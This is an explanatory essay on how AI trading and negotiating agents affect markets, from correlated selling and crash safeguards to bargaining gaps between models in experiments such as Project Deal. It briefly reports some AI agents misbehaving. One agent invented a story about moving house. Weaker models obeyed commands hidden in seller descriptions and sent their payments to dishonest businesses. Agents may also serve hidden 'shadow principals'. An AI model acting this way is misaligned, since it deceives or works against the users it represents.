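Some of the bids that remained were "stub quotes", absurd prices that market makers posted because a rule required them to always quote something. Sell orders worked down the order book until they reached these quotes. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, briefly fell from about $40 to one cent. Shares in the auction house Sotheby's briefly sold for almost $100,000.

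More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices more than 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed and let the rest stand. Someone who had sold 100 shares of a $40 stock at $15 each therefore got them back, while someone who had sold them at $17 each lost $2,300.

Many of the losers were individual investors with stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, said the crash had triggered an estimated $2 billion of these orders. If the investors sold at 10% below the day's closing price, they lost over $200 million, and the buyers gained the same amount.

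The cancellations also hurt some traders. A trader who had bought Accenture shares at $1 and resold them at $30 had the purchase canceled but still had to deliver the shares, which now cost about $40. Firms told the regulators' staff that they had been less willing to buy because they were unsure which trades would stand.

### Who caused it?

CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, objected to the emphasis on one seller. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and called the order legitimate. But much of that volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts, and investors who wanted to increase theirs bought about 50,000. The program had sold 35,000 by then, more than the 30,000 difference between those sales and purchases.

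In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with spoofing. For more than two hours before the crash, his program had displayed false sell orders worth up to about $200 million, at times over a fifth of all those visible in the E-mini market. The CFTC alleged he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

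Sarao's plea did not settle whether he had caused the crash. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin, in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, thought it highly unlikely that he had, and found the data consistent with the regulators' original explanation. He had used the same tactic on many other days when nothing unusual followed. He may have weakened a fragile market a little, but the large sale explains much more of the fall.

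### The arithmetic of similar agents

In 2010 one very large program started the selling. Many small agents can have the same effect if they tend to sell at the same time. Suppose N agents each sell an amount that varies from hour to hour with a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between any two agents' sales is ρ. Then

variance of total selling = Nσ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Each agent contributes σ² by itself, which gives Nσ². Each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of agents adds ρσ², because two agents that sell together produce bigger totals than two that sell at random times. The square root of the variance is the size of a typical swing. For 100 agents whose sales each vary by about 1,000 shares:

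| Correlation ρ | Typical swing in total sales | Number of independent agents in effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 shares | 100 |
| 0.1 | 33,000 shares | 9 |
| 0.5 | 71,000 shares | 2 |
| 1 | 100,000 shares | 1 |

Raising ρ from 0 to 0.5 makes the swings about seven times as large, even though no agent trades more. The last column gives the effective number of independent agents, N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ], which is only about two for a million agents when ρ is 0.5.

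In *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall (2024), a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee speaking for himself, gave a reason to expect high correlation among AI traders. Human traders differ, he argued, partly because none of them can take in all the information. If AI traders can, he expected investors to give their money to whichever design performs best, and the others to disappear. Such a market might be more efficient in good times and more brittle in a crisis. Hall called his view an intuition and acknowledged that AI traders could turn out to be as diverse as people.

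### A run on a simulated fund

Whether similar agents act alike depends on how they make decisions. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compares two agent designs in a simulated run on an investment fund. Of the fund's 50 investors, 30 are agents that can withdraw early and 20 are passive investors who never do. To pay those who leave, the fund has to sell assets at a loss, using up $125 of assets for every $100 it pays out.

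Suppose each share is worth $100 today and the fund's investments will grow by 20%. Their formula gives these payments:

| What the 30 agents do | An agent that leaves | An agent that stays | Each passive investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stay | – | $120 | $120 |
| 29 leave and one stays | $100 | $79 | $79 |
| All leave | $100 | – | $75 |

An agent should stay if it expects the others to stay, and leave if it expects more than 20 of them to leave. Either outcome is stable, so a run can happen simply because everyone expects one. The passive investors, who have no part in the run, lose $45 each.

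Some of the agents used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the collusion experiments. They coordinated almost perfectly, all leaving when growth would be below about 12% and all staying when it would be higher. In a riskier version, the fund either doubled its money or lost everything. The Q-learning agents then left even when the odds were good enough that staying paid better on average, whatever the others did. This was the hot stove effect again, since the agents stopped staying after a few total losses.

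The other agents ran on R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They calculated the average payoff correctly, and the risk of total loss hardly affected them. But when both outcomes were stable, copies of the same model with the same instructions made different guesses about what the others would do, and only some of them left. When each received a slightly different private estimate of the fund's prospects, they all reasoned that the others would leave if their estimates fell below some cutoff, and their behaviour became much easier to predict.

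So a shared model does not guarantee a correlation of 1, and the simpler agents were more dangerous here. However, the language models' instructions included the payoff formula. Ana's savings agent would have no such formula during a panic. It would have to judge from the same headlines and falling prices as other agents.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is testing more realistic conditions with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), language-model agents and rule-following programs will manage portfolios in the same simulated market so researchers can see what makes their decisions more alike. BIS also plans to test ways of changing the agents' behaviour under stress. It has not yet published results.

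### Agents that manage savings

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, October 2026) simulates agents that manage ordinary people's savings. Each agent forms a view of the market, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk every day and trades. The simulation uses 33 years of price data for 20 large American companies. Half of the agents sell when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve their client's investments after a loss of 15%.

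In the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents' own trading pushed the market down by at least 0.6% when they managed 1% of the market, and by at least 2.2% when they managed 15%. These falls were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by an older kind of automated adviser that had the same opinions and reviewed each client once a month on staggered dates.

Kohli also replayed past crises with the agents added. When they held 10% of the market, the fall of early 2020 deepened from about 40% to about 48%. The slower declines of 2008 and 2022 ended no lower than they had in reality, because the agents sold early and bought back before the bottom.

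Part of the danger is that selling lowers the price, which triggers more selling. If every fall of 1% causes sales that lower the price by a further κ%, an initial fall of 1% grows to 1/(1 − κ)%, which is 2% at κ = 0.5 and 5% at κ = 0.8. This feedback was much weaker in Kohli's main simulations because each additional sale moved the price less than the one before.

One AI provider had about 80% of chatbot use in September 2026, and Kohli estimates that the agents' opinions therefore correlate at about 0.5. At that correlation, even a large number of agents has only about two independent opinions among them. Surprisingly, spreading the clients evenly over ten providers did almost nothing to reduce market-wide selling. This is because opinions mostly move money from one company's shares to another's, while the automatic risk rules make everyone sell everything at once. Sharing a model mattered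 much more when one provider's model went wrong. The same error lowered the market by about 1% if that provider served 80% of clients, and by 0.2% if it served 10%.

Changing the rules worked better. Giving clients different risk settings reduced the extreme falls by 52%, and spreading each sale over five days reduced them by 24%. Adding a limit on the agents' total trading in a crisis brought the reduction to 63%, with no measurable cost to clients.

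The exact figures are uncertain because the simulated agents follow rules and are not language models, and the model has no bargain-hunters who buy when prices fall too far. No real data exist on such trading at this scale to check the model against. The distinction between similar opinions and similar selling rules is more likely to hold up because it does not depend on exact numbers.

### Warnings and trading halts

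In her June speech to the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Breeden warned that agents might react alike and might drift from their original goals. She said the Bank of England could use simulations to explore safeguards, including trading halts, "kill switches" for faulty AI, and agents whose objectives include public aims. British MPs had complained in January that the regulators' "wait-and-see approach" was exposing the public to serious harm, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

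By November the warnings had broadened. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reported Hall's view that autonomous agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten liquidity. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, noted that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control individual agents and interactions among groups of them. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that the Bank's committee thinks agents could speed up withdrawals of deposits and investments, even if each works as intended. However, the committee considers their use in the most important financial functions limited, and wants safeguards to grow with the agents' authority.

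In an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of firms had agents that could act within set limits and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that these percentages come from just 105 firms, and they describe only those firms. They also cover far more than trading.

Trading halts have the longest record of these safeguards. The five-second pause in 2010 was enough for buyers to return, and American exchanges later introduced pauses for individual shares. But these pauses occurred 1,278 times on 24 August 2015, and traders struggled to price funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and abandoned it within a week, after it twice closed the market for the day. Investors who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it begins.

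A kill switch at a single firm can make a crash worse. In 2010 many market makers in effect switched themselves off, and their bids disappeared while others kept selling. A market-wide halt stops the sellers as well.

An agent's reward could include a term for public aims, such as a penalty for selling heavily when few bids remain. If only one firm added the penalty, it would earn less than its rivals, so regulators would probably have to require it of every firm. But if all agents had the same penalty, they might all stop selling at the same point and then resume together.

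### Does anyone have to keep trading?

A crash would do less harm if some traders had to keep buying. Market makers are the best candidates because they profit from ordinary investors in calm times and sometimes receive lower fees or other privileges in return for quoting prices. Investors who place stop-loss orders also rely on them. A market maker that accepts these privileges and then bids one cent a share technically keeps its promise to quote prices, but its bid is useless to investors who need to sell. The Securities and Exchange Commission accepted this argument and banned such quotes, known as stub quotes, in late 2010. Market makers in large companies' shares must now generally bid within 8% of the best price.

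The argument has narrow limits. A firm that can't tell whether its data are correct has a good reason to stop. One that had to keep buying all the way down could go bankrupt, leaving fewer market makers the next day, and would charge wider spreads in calm times to cover the risk. For these reasons the American rule requires only a small bid, which prevents absurd prices but would hardly have slowed the sale of 75,000 contracts. The fast traders in the E-mini had made no promise to anyone, and Ana has made none either, so her agent may stop buying at any time.

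Refraining from selling is different because it can lose the user money. Suppose the other 29 agents in the simulated fund are leaving. If Ana's agent stays, she gets $79 instead of $100, and the 20 passive investors gain about $3.60 each, or $71 in total. A utilitarian would want the agent to stay. Most people would call that generous, but an agent that gave away a fifth of Ana's savings without asking would have betrayed her.

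But if all 30 agents have to stay, she gets $120. She loses nothing under a rule that binds everyone, so she has no good reason to oppose it.

### Does one small sale count?

A seller might say that one sale makes no real difference. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong made a similar argument about climate change in *It's Not My Fault* (2005). One Sunday drive in a gas-guzzling car is neither necessary nor sufficient for any climate disaster, so he found no convincing principle that makes it wrong. He still thought governments have a duty to act.

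Shelly Kagan replied to arguments of this kind in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). If one act in a thousand sets off a harm, and nobody can tell which, each act carries a thousandth of the blame in expectation. Suppose a thousand agents may sell, and one of those sales will start a crash that costs outsiders $1 million. Each sale then has an expected cost of $1,000, which is not negligible.

Critics answer that the real chance is often much smaller than the average. On a calm day, market makers absorb a sale of 100 shares, but when bids are scarce, as on the afternoon of the flash crash, almost any sale moves the price. The size of the sale matters too. Ana could truthfully say that her 100 shares did not cause a crash, but Waddell & Reed, which sold $4.1 billion of contracts in 20 minutes with no limit on price, could not. Although the firm broke no rule that anyone has identified, it was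 careless, because it had used a slower method before.

### Does anyone have to be different?

A duty to differ sounds odd, because whether an agent is different depends on what the others do, and Ana can't find out how a million other agents are set. Deliberate differences can also be useless. When Kohli added random noise to the agents' opinions, trading multiplied, clients lost money, and the extreme falls did not shrink.

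The company that supplies the agents is in a much better position. If it tells a million clients' agents to sell after a 15% loss, they act like one enormous seller, and the company can't claim that its contribution is small. It could instead give some clients a limit of 13% and others 17%. Nobody can show that 15% is better for a given saver than 14%, and the clients in Kohli's model did no worse with varied settings. Where the choice makes no difference to the client, loyalty to that client gives the company no reason to refuse to vary the limits. It would have a reason if some clients got a limit that was wrong for them.

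Several companies may also choose the same rule without knowing that the others have. Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even a random collection of people can be responsible for failing to organize when it is obvious that they could prevent a harm only by acting together, as when bystanders watch a beating that any three of them could stop. Trading companies are better placed to organize than bystanders, because they have lawyers, trade associations and time. Kohli describes a way for them to add up their clients' trades under encryption, so that a regulator sees only the total. If such a system is cheap, companies that refuse to join will find it harder to say later that they could not have known.

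### Who should pay?

The Bank's committee considers liability and compensation unresolved, according to Business Quarter. Hall said that managers who choose a complex model are responsible when it behaves differently from the simplified account they relied on. The Financial Conduct Authority also expects senior managers to be personally responsible for their firms' AI systems. Holding managers responsible works when an agent is faulty, but less well when every agent behaves exactly as described and the harm comes from their combined actions.

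A fund can charge departing investors for the losses their withdrawals cause. If each agent that leaves the simulated fund receives only what its share of the assets fetches in a quick sale, it gets $80 instead of $100. Those who stay then receive $120 however many others leave, so they have no reason to rush out. Many European funds use a version of this, called swing pricing. It protects passive investors before they lose anything, and nobody has to establish who was at fault.

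A share market has no fund from which to deduct the cost, and the damage is harder to define. If the bad news is true, sellers do something useful by lowering the price. If it is false, those who sell at the bottom lose, but the buyers gain as much. Charging every seller would also discourage people from protecting their savings, and might make them sell earlier to avoid the charge.

Courts have dealt with untraceable harm before. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had been harmed before birth by a drug that many companies sold, but could not prove which company had made the pills their mothers took. California's Supreme Court let them recover from the makers in proportion to each one's share of the market. Suppliers of trading agents could similarly pay into a compensation fund in proportion to how much their agents sell in a crisis. The comparison is imperfect because each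 woman's injury came from a particular company's pills, and the drug was defective, whereas a sensible stop-loss rule is not. The case for payment is therefore strongest against a supplier that knew its agents would all sell together and could have varied their settings at no cost to its clients, but didn't.

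## When one side has the better agent: Anthropic's Project Deal

Since identical agents can all sell at once, some variety makes a market safer. But if agents vary in quality, people with worse agents may lose money to people with better ones. Anthropic tested this in December 2025 by letting its Claude models trade its employees' belongings. *Project Deal* (2026) describes the experiment, which was unusual because the agents bargained over real goods for real people.

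### One week, four markets

The participants were 69 volunteers from Anthropic's San Francisco office.

1. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain.
2. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent and gave each person $100 to spend.
3. The agents traded in channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service. A program called on them in random order to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The volunteers could not intervene or approve anything.
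4. The volunteers rated the results and then met to exchange the goods.

Anthropic ran four such markets at once, with the same people and belongings. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The volunteers learned about this difference only after completing the survey. Anthropic honored only the deals from one all-Opus market, so nobody lost money by having the weaker agent.

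In the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Not all of them were sensible. One volunteer's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another agent, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, made up a story about having just moved house.

### What the stronger model was worth

Anthropic could compare prices for the same item across markets. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic estimated these effects of having Opus instead of Haiku, using all four markets for the prices and only the two mixed markets for the other measures:

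| Measure | Effect of having Opus |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 7 percentage points higher, not statistically significant |

The median price was $12, so these differences are large. Haiku's worse prices would have cost someone about $14 if they made the real market's average number of trades, 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases. That money would have gone to colleagues with better agents, but when a deal never happens, both sides lose what they would have gained from it.

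The price estimates may somewhat overstate Opus's bargaining skill, because the agents chose their own trading partners and Opus may have found more eager ones. Comparing simple averages exaggerates the gap further, because the items sold were not always the same. By that comparison, Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. Sellers who did so received about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices. Buyers who did so paid no less.

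*Agentic Interactions* (2025), by Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra, reports a contrasting result. In its experimental market, the person who wrote an agent's instructions mattered at least as much as the information or code the agents shared. The abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), calls the skill of instructing an agent "machine fluency" and suggests that it could be a new source of inequality. The two findings may be compatible, because in Project Deal Claude interviewed everyone about what they wanted and Anthropic supplied the instructions, so each person's skill at writing them mattered less.

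### Did people notice?

The volunteers rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 in the middle. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. The volunteers also ranked their overall results in the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku.

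Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this, but the rankings are less informative. If all 28 people had chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about 35% of the time. The result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 of the 28 had made the same choice, so the test could easily have missed a real preference.

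People may also have had good reason to call both prices fair. Someone who would have accepted $30 for the bicycle can be content with $38, and can't tell from a single sale that another agent would have got $27 more.

The volunteers were colleagues willing to let an AI trade for them, the goods were cheap, and Anthropic supplied the spending money. A landlord or a car dealer would have more reason to exploit a weak agent. Anthropic also sells both models, so it benefits if people believe that the more expensive one bargains better. People didn't haggle for themselves in any of the four markets, so the experiment can't show whether having Haiku as an agent was worse than having no agent.

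### Unequal agents in simulated markets

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested larger differences between agents by having language models play invented buyers and sellers of electronics, vehicles and houses. When a weak model sold to a strong one, it received 9.5% less on average than a strong seller would have, and 14% less in the worst case. Weak buyers paid about 2% more, which would be $400 on a $20,000 car.

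Weak models also made mistakes. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for the strong model, DeepSeek-R1. Some agents revealed a generous budget when the seller asked and then paid more than the list price.

Agents with small budgets won larger discounts, which seems to favour poorer users. This is partly because an agent with a small budget has to refuse high prices, but agents with large budgets also tended to accept the first price they could afford.

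*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft simulation in which up to 100 customers' agents dealt with 300 businesses' agents. The customers wanted particular dishes or building services, and extras such as parking. Some businesses tried to manipulate the customers' agents with fake awards, scare stories about competitors, or commands hidden in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to manipulate, and hidden commands often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest business.

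Stronger models had weaknesses too. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones. A restaurant could therefore gain more from a faster agent than from better food, much as trading firms gain from faster links. The models also made worse choices when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three. The customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o but by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model.

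A larger or more expensive model is not always the better agent. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports no consistent link between a model's size and its bargaining results. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which concerns supply contracts, the split of the gains depended heavily on which company made the models. Buyers received 32% to 40% of the gains with OpenAI models and 70% to 73% with Qwen models. Capability mattered more for avoiding losses. The least capable models accepted loss-making contracts at rates of 16.5% and 22.4% in two versions of the experiment, while the most capable models never accepted one.

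### Is it like hiring a better lawyer?

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin et al., 2025) points out that societies already tolerate large differences in the legal and financial advice people can afford. It asks whether differences between AI agents should be held to a stricter standard, but does not answer.

The comparison to hiring a skilled person works well for a single honest deal. In Project Deal, an Opus agent offered a lab-grown ruby for $60 and let several buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. The buyer who paid $65 has no more reason to complain about the seller than if the seller had hired a shrewd auctioneer.

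The comparison to lawyers works less well for a company that deals with thousands of people. A good lawyer has time for only a few clients, so a landlord rarely uses one to argue with a tenant over $50. With software, the landlord could use its best negotiator in every such dispute. Sharp and colleagues compare running many agents to directing a workforce. They treat the number of agents a person can use as a source of inequality, separate from the agents' quality and from whether the person has access to any.

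But copying could also reduce inequality. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues explain in *The Coasean Singularity?* that human negotiators can charge high fees partly because the best ones are scarce. A developer can run as many copies of its best model as it has computers for. If poorer people get a worse model, the reason is more likely to be the price of the best one than its scarcity.

The legal system also partly offsets inequality between lawyers. A judge applies the same law to both sides, the loser can often appeal, and since *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963) American states have had to provide a lawyer for people accused of serious crimes who cannot afford one. When AI agents negotiate the price of a bicycle, nobody reviews the price to see whether one agent was better than the other.

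A lawyer must also not serve someone else's interests at the client's expense. Stocker and Lehr (2025) warn in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* that an AI agent may have "shadow principals", such as its developer or an advertiser, whose influence the user can't see. An agent that always recommended an advertiser's shop might cost its user more than a poor negotiator would.

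### When the loser cannot tell

People often can't judge their agents, just as they often can't judge their lawyers. This weakens the usual defence of unequal services, which is that anyone who is dissatisfied can go elsewhere. Someone who got $38 for the bicycle and thought it a fair price has no reason to look for another agent, so the company that supplied the agent loses no customers and has little reason to improve it.

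The user's complaint is mainly against that company. The person on the other side probably doesn't know which agent is better, and has done nothing dishonest. The company can run both of its models on the same sales and measure the difference. In Project Deal, the gap was roughly 13% of the average price. If the company knows that its free agent gets that much less for the same goods, and still describes it as a skilled negotiator, it is misleading its customers.

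A user who knows about the gap and chooses the cheaper agent has much less reason to complain. That choice makes sense if the better agent costs $20 more but would improve the user's prices by only $14.

### Disclosure

The simplest remedy is to tell people how well their agents perform. Stocker and Lehr want a system for measuring the results of bargaining between agents, and Sharp and colleagues suggest testing free and premium agents on the same tasks. Most users would learn very little from the model's name, especially since a model's size doesn't reliably predict its performance. They would learn more from a statement that the free agent sold the same 100 items for 13% less than the premium one.

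Users need to know about their own agent's weaknesses, but telling the other side about them is riskier. A strong agent could search for people with weak agents and make offers only to them.

Agents could also be required to reveal their users' true limits, but this does not reliably make deals more equal. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten recent models in simulated bargaining. They scored each agreed price by how evenly it divided the gains:

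score = 4 × (v − p) × (p − c) / (v − c)²

Here v is the most the buyer would pay, c is the seller's cost and p is the price. If v is $100 and c is $60, a price of $80 scores 1, and a price of $98 scores 0.19.

When two copies of the model Grok 4.7 could exchange up to six messages, revealing both limits raised the agreement rate from 80% to 100% but lowered the average score of the agreements from 0.89 to 0.17. Sellers took 98.7% of the gains when they made the first offer and 17.4% when the buyer did. However, revealing the limits improved the overall results for seven of the ten models.

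The better-informed side doesn't always win, either. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that when one agent had more information than the other, the gains went in the opposite direction from what game theory predicts. A rule requiring Ana's agent to reveal her lowest price might help her against one model but hurt her badly against another.

### A guaranteed minimum

Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that every citizen is entitled to an agent good enough to be useful. The idea draws on John Rawls's primary goods, things such as income and basic liberties that people need whatever else they want from life. A government could run a public agent or subsidize private ones, and richer people could still buy better ones.

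Deciding what is good enough is difficult. An agent that negotiates well today may be outmatched next year, when shops have upgraded theirs. Sharp and colleagues add that a single official provider could lock people in and weaken competition. Capping the strongest agents instead could hold back useful innovation.

A minimum standard based on safety would be easier to define than one based on winning. An agent should never exceed its user's budget, accept a deal that leaves the user worse off, or obey commands hidden in a seller's advertisement. Today's weaker models fail such tests often enough to matter, and these failures can cost users far more than a slightly worse price would. They do the most harm to people with little money.

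*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions another proposal, to certify agents and let them deal only with others of similar ability. This might suit a second-hand market, where people can choose between many buyers. It would work badly for a tenant whose landlord has a strong agent, because the tenant can't rent the same flat from somebody else. It would also give people with weak agents fewer trading partners.

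### Neutral mediators

Agents rarely find the best deal by themselves. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), Claude reached agreements that came close to the largest possible total gain in 21.2% of tasks. Only 8.5% of its agreements also split the gain reasonably evenly.

A mediator that knows both sides' limits could do better. Erdogan and colleagues added one to a simulated exchange of goods to maximize total gains, and it achieved nearly the best possible total. Its proposals still needed both agents' agreement. But the largest total can be divided very unevenly, so a mediator meant to protect weak agents would need an explicit rule for sharing the gains.

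Suppose the mediator always splits the difference. Ana would sell her bicycle for $30 or more and Ben would pay up to $80, so the price would be $55. If Ana's agent falsely reports a minimum of $60, the price rises to $70. If Ben's agent also claims he can pay only $50, there is no deal. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under fairly general conditions, no bargaining rule can secure every worthwhile trade between people with private limits unless an outsider subsidizes it. A mediator can reduce a clever agent's advantage, but an agent that is better at misreporting may still gain.

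The owner of a marketplace can also mediate by deciding which tools agents may use. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, give an invented example in which two firms can each use a costly or a cheap model, and the second can add a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes bargaining more efficient but also gives the second firm a larger share.

| Rule | First firm | Second firm | Total |
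|---|---|---|---|
| Tool allowed | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Tool banned | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Both firms choose the cheap model in either case. The ban raises the total but makes the second firm slightly worse off, so that firm would probably object. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that banning legitimate tools can reduce efficiency and discourage innovation. A price-checking tool might also keep Ana from selling her bicycle for $38. A marketplace would help weaker users more by giving everyone the tool than by banning it.

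Such rules are not yet standard. Aldridge notes that technical standards already cover how agents connect to services, pay and prove their identity, but not who gets something that many agents compete for.

### Equal starting budgets

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes giving every user the same amount of a special currency. Their agents would use it to bid for shared resources, such as computing power or priority in a queue. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined people with equal money bidding for everything a society had to share. The outcome of the auction passes his "envy test" if nobody would rather have another person's purchases and leftover money than their own.

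Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 credits. Ana's agent pays 60 for an early slot on a shared computer, leaving her with 40. Ben's agent pays 30 for a later slot, leaving him with 70. If Ana cares more about speed and Ben would rather save his credits, neither envies the other.

Suppose Ana's agent is worse at bidding and pays 90 credits for the same slot. She has only 10 left and may well envy Ben, although they began with equal budgets. Tomašev and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and also note that people without agents could not take part. In Project Deal, everyone started with the same $100, and people represented by Opus still did better.

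Better auction rules could make skill less important. If the highest bidder wins a single item but pays only the second-highest bid, an agent does best by bidding what the item is worth to its user. A weak agent can follow that strategy as well as a strong one. Spreading a fixed budget over many auctions would still take skill, but a mistake like Ana's would cost her less whenever the next bid was well below hers.

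Equal budgets also can't remove inequalities outside the auction. They might give Ana and Ben equal access to a computer, but they would not help Ana negotiate her rent.

### Could cheap agents help people who bargain badly?

People are already unequal negotiators without AI agents, though all these remedies treat unequal agents as the problem. Most families buy a home only a few times, often from someone advised by a professional who sells homes every week. Shahidi and colleagues hope that agents drawing on millions of past transactions will give every user the bargaining power of a frequent trader. They expect people to adopt AI agents first in markets such as housing and job search, where people already rely on human agents or large matching sites.

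Agents might make everyone better off without making people more equal. Suppose Ana would get $30 for her bicycle by haggling herself. A cheap agent that gets $38 makes her $8 better off, even if her neighbour's expensive agent would get $65. But if the buyer also switches from haggling in person to using a strong agent, Ana's cheap agent might get her only $28.

The existing evidence gives little support to the hope that agents will make results more equal. In the market studied by Imas, Lee and Misra, results were at least as unequal when agents negotiated as when people did. Agents may still have helped the worst negotiators, but testing that would require comparing how the same people fared with and without an agent.

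The case for cheap agents is stronger when users mainly need help finding something suitable. In the Microsoft simulation, the better models served customers better than picking the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignoring extras such as parking, even though the models had an imperfect search tool. A good match benefits the customer without taking money from a weaker negotiator. Sharp and colleagues suggest that public agents could also fill in forms and claim benefits for people who now miss out. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* adds that agents could weaken online platforms' power over their users, which may be a larger source of inequality than the agents themselves.

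A bargaining gap matters more when agents bargain often. Tomašev and colleagues think competition could lead to "high-frequency negotiation", with agents constantly bargaining over small things such as bookings and places in a queue. A $2.45 disadvantage is trivial to someone who buys one second-hand item a year. Over 1,000 purchases it would add up to $2,450, and the buyer might still consider each purchase fair.
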